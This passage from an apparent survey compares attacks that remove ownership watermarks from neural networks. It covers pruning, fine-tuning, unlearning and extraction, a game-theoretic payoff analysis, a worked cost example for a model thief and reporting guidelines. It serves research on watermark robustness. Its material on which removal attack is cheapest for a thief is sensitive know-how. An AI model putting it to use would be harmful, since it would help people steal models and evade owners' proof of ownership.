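| Dataset access | Graded | Graded | Graded | Listed |
| Watermark knowledge | Graded | Graded | – | Same for all attacks |
| Access to the model | – | – | Graded | Listed |
| Failure to remove | – | Graded | – | Measured |

The first three papers use three grades: low or none, medium, and high. The next table combines medium and high as "higher", which is enough to show where the papers disagree.

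| Attack | Graded by | Utility loss | Training cost | Dataset access | Watermark knowledge | Access to the model | Failure to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | Yan | Higher | Low | Low | Higher | – | – |
| Pruning | Lu | Higher | – | Low | Low | – | Higher |
| Pruning | Qiu | Higher | Low | Low | – | Higher | – |
| Fine-tuning | Yan | Low | Higher | Higher | Higher | – | – |
| Fine-tuning | Lu | Higher | – | Higher | Low | – | Higher |
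| Fine-tuning | Qiu | Higher | Higher | Higher | – | Higher | – |
| Unlearning | Lu | Low | – | Higher | Higher | – | Low |
| Unlearning | Qiu | Low | Higher | Low | – | Higher | – |
| Extraction | Yan | Higher | Higher | Higher | Low | – | – |
| Extraction | Qiu | Low | Higher | Higher | – | Low | – |
| Overwriting | Yan | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | – | – |

The papers agree that pruning damages the model and needs little data, but disagree about whether it requires knowledge of the watermark. Lu and colleagues are more convincing, because anyone can set small weights to zero without knowing how the owner marked the model. Yan and colleagues explain why overwriting requires such knowledge, but not why pruning or fine-tuning would.

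Researchers grade the utility loss of fine-tuning differently depending on whether they assume the thief has enough data and computation to preserve the model's quality. Yan and colleagues grade the loss low, but note that quality would suffer without enough of both.

The grade for how much data unlearning attacks need dropped to low between 2023 and 2026, probably because the attacks changed. Lu and colleagues wrote that all existing unlearning attacks needed the owner's training data, then developed one that needs little or none. Qiu and colleagues count that newer attack as unlearning.

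The grades for failure are the hardest to interpret. Lu and colleagues give unlearning a low failure grade, meaning it removes watermarks well. But in another table of their paper, the unlearning attack they tested removed only one of ten watermarks, while pruning removed two and fine-tuning five. They presumably graded unlearning only on the watermarks it was designed to remove, and counted its narrow range under watermark knowledge instead.

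Mi Zhang and Min Yang of Fudan University co-wrote all three papers, so agreement between the tables is weaker evidence than it would be if the papers were independent. The disagreements show how much the grades depend on what each paper is about.

### When one attack is plainly better

Comparing two attacks is easy if one is at least as good on every count. Let c_k(A) be the cost of attack A on count k. Attack A dominates attack B if

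c_k(A) ≤ c_k(B) for every k, and c_k(A) < c_k(B) for at least one k.

(Lukas and colleagues use "dominant" in another sense, for an attack that removes every watermark.)

In Yan and colleagues' table, neural structural obfuscation dominates all the other attacks. It causes no utility loss and requires no training, dataset access or knowledge of the scheme, while each of the other attacks does worse on at least two of these four criteria. It would no longer dominate fine-tuning if the table had a fifth column for permanence, because an owner who kept the original model can reverse the obfuscation.

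In the table of Qiu and colleagues, neither extraction nor pruning dominates the other, because each is better on two counts. Extraction needs only query access to the model and preserves its quality, but it takes a lot of data and training. Pruning takes hardly any data or training, but it requires access to the weights and lowers the model's quality. Counting advantages doesn't help to rank them either, because a thief may care far more about losing ten points of accuracy than about saving an hour of computation.

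Access to the model differs from the other budget items because an attacker either has the weights or doesn't. A customer who can only send queries can't prune the model, whatever the rest of their budget. Lukas and colleagues point out that an attacker with the weights can also run every attack that needs only queries. Extraction's low access requirement is therefore no advantage to this attacker, and a comparison of their options can omit the access column.

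Without the access column, unlearning does at least as well as extraction on every measure in the table of Qiu and colleagues. Both preserve the model's quality, unlearning needs less data, and unlearning can't be graded worse on training because extraction is already graded high. Qiu and colleagues left extraction out of their experiments for much the same reason. But if a column for knowledge of the watermark replaces the access column, the two attacks again can't be ranked, because Yan and colleagues grade extraction as needing no such knowledge and Lu and colleagues grade unlearning as needing some.

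More generally, adding a count to a budget can break dominance or settle a tie, but it can't rank two attacks that already have one advantage each. A more complete budget therefore tends to rank fewer attacks. If the costs of two attacks were unrelated and never tied, one would dominate the other on n counts with probability

2 × (1/2)ⁿ,

which is 1 in 8 for four counts and 1 in 32 for six. In practice it probably happens less often still, because most attacks do better on one count by doing worse on another.

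Lukas and colleagues apply the same idea to watermarking schemes rather than attacks. They plot each scheme by the utility loss from the best attack against it and the watermark accuracy that remained, then pick out the schemes that no other scheme beats on both. On CIFAR-10 these were Content, DeepMarks and the scheme of Jia and colleagues, and on ImageNet only the scheme of Jia and colleagues. However, the attacks had already pushed every watermark below the decision threshold, where differences in watermark accuracy mean very little, so utility loss is the more informative of the two measures.

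### What is lost in a coarse grade

Researchers who propose an attack usually grade it themselves. Yan and colleagues give theirs the best grade on every criterion, and Lu and colleagues rate theirs low on utility loss, failure and watermark knowledge. The experiments mostly support these grades, but the researchers also chose the criteria. Yan and colleagues omit permanence, where their attack is weak. Lu and colleagues leave out training cost, although their attack has to optimise hundreds of images for each class before it can remove a watermark.

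Pegoraro and colleagues similarly introduce DeepEclipse by criticising earlier attacks for needing either knowledge of the scheme or data for further training. This is reasonable, since researchers tend to publish a new attack because some part of its budget is smaller. But a reader should check which parts of the budget are missing from the paper as well as which are small.

Most of the grades also apply to whole families of attacks, whose members can differ greatly. Qiu and colleagues give extraction a high training cost because the attacker often has to train a network from scratch. Transfer learning is also a form of extraction, but it was one of the fast attacks in the benchmark. Extraction's high grade for data may also be going out of date. In *Dataset Reduction and Watermark Removal via Self-supervised Learning for Model Extraction Attack*, Luan, Tan and colleagues (2026) aim to make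 extraction work with a smaller dataset while also removing the watermark.

Any cutoff between two grades puts some very different attacks in the same grade and some very similar ones in different grades. In the benchmark, attacks that take 1% and 24% of the training time both count as fast, but one that takes 26% counts as medium. Even a grade of "none" can be approximate. Yan and colleagues grade the training cost of their attack as "none" in their paper, but describe it more exactly in their conference slides as a little scalar computation.

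Differences between experiments can also affect the grades. Yan and colleagues study white-box watermarks, which they regard as more closely tied to the model's performance, while the other two tables cover black-box watermarks. Pruning may therefore damage a model more in one case than in the other. In the benchmark, extraction attacks also had more data than attacks on the weights. The extra data may explain some of the accuracy that extraction preserved, so any table that lists extraction's utility loss should list the amount of data next to it.

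Comparing budgets is only useful for attacks that remove the watermark. On ImageNet, the noise watermark survived transfer learning, but retraining from scratch removed it. Of these two attacks, only retraining is therefore relevant to a thief facing that watermark, even though transfer learning looks better on every budget measure if the attacker can download a suitable network for free.

A sensible comparison uses one watermark and one criterion for success, excludes the attacks that fail, and compares the budgets of the rest. Averaging an attack's budget over all the watermarks it was tried on would make a weak attack look efficient. Pruning, for example, takes very little computation whether or not it removes the watermark.

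### The game between owner and attacker

An attack's success also depends on its settings and those of the watermark. In the benchmark, for instance, the owner could stamp CIFAR-10 trigger images with a white square 8 or 16 pixels wide, and the attacker could prune 10% to 95% of the weights. Lukas and colleagues therefore treat the choice of settings as a game.

They arrange the results in a payoff matrix V, with a row for each setting of the attack and a column for each setting of the watermark. Every entry is the outcome of one experiment:

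V(a, d) = the surrogate model's test accuracy if attack setting a succeeds against watermark setting d, and 0 if it fails.

The owner picks the column whose largest entry is smallest,

d* = argmin_d max_a V(a, d),

and the attacker picks the best row in that column. The result is a Nash equilibrium if neither side could then do better by changing only its own choice.

Here is a small example with invented numbers:

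| | Weakly embedded watermark | Strongly embedded watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Gentle fine-tuning | 93 | 0 |
| Harsh fine-tuning | 90 | 89 |

If the owner embeds the watermark weakly, the attacker fine-tunes gently and gets a model with 93% accuracy. If the owner embeds it strongly, gentle fine-tuning fails, and the attacker has to fine-tune harshly and accept 89%. The owner prefers the second outcome, which is also an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing strategy alone. The owner would raise the attacker's payoff to 90 by switching to the weak watermark, and the attacker would reduce it to zero by switching to gentle fine-tuning.

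Lukas and colleagues use the same game for several comparisons by changing the options open to the attacker and the owner. To test a scheme, they let the attacker choose among all attacks and settings, while the owner can change only that scheme's settings. To test whether one attack removes the watermarks of every scheme, they let the owner choose among all schemes and settings, while the attacker can change only that attack's settings. If the owner can find a column in which every entry is zero, the attack is not dominant by their definition.

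Not every matrix has an equilibrium of this simple kind. Suppose that one attack setting removes only small stamps and another removes only large ones:

| | Small stamp | Large stamp |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 1 | 93 | 0 |
| Setting 2 | 0 | 91 |

By the rule above, the owner chooses the large stamp, because its largest entry is 91, compared with 93 for the small stamp. The attacker responds with setting 2. The owner would then prefer the small stamp, because setting 2 fails against it, but the attacker would switch to setting 1, and so on.

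The owner can lower the attacker's average payoff by choosing the stamp size at random and keeping the choice secret. If p is the probability of a small stamp, setting 1 gives the attacker 93p on average and setting 2 gives 91(1 − p). These are equal at p = 91/184, or about 49%, where the attacker's average payoff is about 46. The rule gives 91, about twice as much, because it assumes that the attacker can respond to the owner's exact choice.

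In the benchmark's main comparison, the attacker doesn't know the owner's settings, so in matrices like the second example the rule would make the watermark look weaker than it is. The extra strength may not help an owner much, because a thief who can't tell which setting will work could try combining them, as Lukas and colleagues did with transfer learning and label smoothing.

A more serious limitation for comparing budgets is that the payoff includes only one of the four parts of the budget, utility loss. In the first example, suppose the attacker could also retrain the network from scratch and reach 89.1% against the strong watermark. In the game, this beats harsh fine-tuning by a tenth of a point, even if it takes the whole training set and a hundred times as much computation. The best attack in the game is the one that leaves the thief with the most accurate model, but a thief might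 choose a different one. Lukas and colleagues report running time and data separately, but neither affects which settings the two sides choose.

The payoff also leaves out the accuracy an owner loses by embedding the watermark. It measures the surrogate's accuracy, not the accuracy lost in the attack, so an owner can lower it by picking a watermark that damages the original model. If embedding reduces a model's accuracy from 94% to 85%, a thief will probably end up with about 85% at best. Few owners would want to protect a model this way. The effect was probably small in the benchmark, where most watermarks reduced the original model's accuracy by about one percentage point, but a designer using the same game should limit the owner to settings that keep the model useful.

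### When removal pays

A thief interested in money would compare the total cost of an attack with the cost of getting a similar model legally. The following condition is only an illustration of how the four costs could be combined. Removing the watermark pays if

computation + data + knowledge + lost quality < the cheaper of training and licensing.

Knowledge here means the cost of finding out how the owner marked the model, such as an engineer's time. Lost quality means the income the thief loses because the surrogate model performs worse. The condition assumes that the thief already has the access the attack requires and that the attack works.

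In an imaginary example, a thief can attack a stolen image classifier in two ways, and each point of accuracy lost costs the thief $2,000. The first attack retrains a network on the stolen model's answers. It needs $1,000 of computation and 50,000 unlabelled images, requires no knowledge of the scheme and loses one point. The second edits the weights directly, without training or data. Its computation costs almost nothing, but finding out about the scheme costs $3,000, and the model loses four points.

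If an image costs p dollars, the first attack costs 1,000 + 50,000p + 2,000 dollars. The second costs 3,000 + 8,000 = 11,000 dollars, whatever the price of an image. An honest developer could license the model for $20,000, or train one with $4,000 of computation and 100,000 images, each costing p dollars to buy and $0.20 to label.

| Price of an image | Retraining attack | Weight-editing attack | Training a model honestly | Licence |
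|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $3,500 | $11,000 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| $0.10 | $8,000 | $11,000 | $34,000 | $20,000 |
| $0.30 | $18,000 | $11,000 | $54,000 | $20,000 |
| $0.50 | $28,000 | $11,000 | $74,000 | $20,000 |

The retraining attack is cheaper than editing the weights if an image costs less than $0.16, and more expensive above that price. Above $0.34 per image, the thief would do better to buy a licence than to retrain. A thief who can scrape holiday photographs from the web would therefore find retraining cheaper, while one who needs medical scans would find editing the weights cheaper.

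The ranking also depends on the thief's business. If each lost point of accuracy costs $5,000 and each image costs $0.30, the retraining attack costs $21,000 and the weight-editing attack $23,000, both more than the licence.

This also explains why dominance is useful despite ranking so few attacks. If one attack dominates another, its total budget is no larger however the components are weighted, provided that no weight is negative. If neither dominates, the weighting determines which has the smaller total, so any overall ranking depends on an assumption about the weights, even if nobody states it. For example, scoring low as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2 and adding up the scores treats a step in training cost as equal to a step in utility loss.

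The condition is harder to use than the example suggests. Computation and many kinds of data have market prices, but the value of a point of accuracy depends on the customer. The cost of learning the scheme also falls quickly once somebody has worked it out. A thief with ten models marked by the same scheme could divide the $3,000 among them, and one who finds the method in a published toolbox might pay almost nothing.

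These totals also omit the risk of getting caught. If the owner still has a 10% chance of proving the theft and would win $100,000, the thief should add an expected cost of $10,000. The weight-editing attack would then cost $21,000, more than the licence. This is one way a watermark can deter theft even if attackers usually remove it. An attack's reliability therefore matters too, but the averages in the budget tables can't show it.

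### What a report of an attack should state

Lukas and colleagues recommend testing a watermark on at least one small dataset, one with large images and one with many classes, because a watermark that survives an attack on CIFAR-10 may not survive it on ImageNet, and vice versa. ImageNet can serve as both of the last two. They also recommend reporting how much data and how many correct labels each attack used.

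A comparison of attacks also needs to explain its decision threshold. For schemes like Blackmarks, researchers can't calculate the threshold and have to measure it by training a number of unmarked models. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the usefulness of their own method.

Their remaining recommendations are to publish all the settings of the watermark and the attack, compare the two at the equilibrium of the game, check the accuracy of each class and give running times relative to training from scratch. These guidelines cover three of the four costs fairly well. They don't ask for watermark knowledge, and they were written for testing watermarks, so a report that aims to compare attacks needs some further details:

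| Subject | What to state |
|---|---|
| Target | The watermarking scheme, its settings, and the model's accuracy before the attack |
| Success | The decision threshold, the false accusation rate behind it and the largest acceptable utility loss |
| Utility loss | The loss at several strengths of the attack, overall and for each class |
| Training cost | Running time and hardware, the time to train the same model from scratch, and any extra computation per query afterwards |
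| Data | The number of examples, their source and how many had correct labels |
| Downloaded models | What they were trained on, and whether an honest developer could use them too |
| Knowledge | Whether the attacker knew the scheme, its settings or the key |
| Access | Whether the attacker needed the weights or only queries, and how many queries |
| Permanence | Whether an owner with the original model could read the watermark again |
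| Failures | Every scheme on which the attack failed, with the costs of the failed attempts |

The entry for knowledge should cover how the researchers chose the attack's settings, since using watermark accuracy to decide when to stop training requires the owner's key. The fairest test is to tune the settings on some watermarks and then run the attack unchanged on others. If the researchers can't do this, they can report results for both the best settings and settings that a thief could choose without the key.

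Attacks should also be run several times, particularly those that start from random noise or random weights. An attack that removes a watermark in six runs out of ten is much less useful to a thief than one that always works, because the thief can't check which runs succeeded. Researchers should therefore report the share of successful runs and the range of budgets across runs, not only the best run.

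Where possible, researchers should rerun an older attack with the same model, data and threshold as the new one. If they copy its figures from an earlier paper instead, a difference of two points in utility loss could come from the model or the amount of data rather than the attack.
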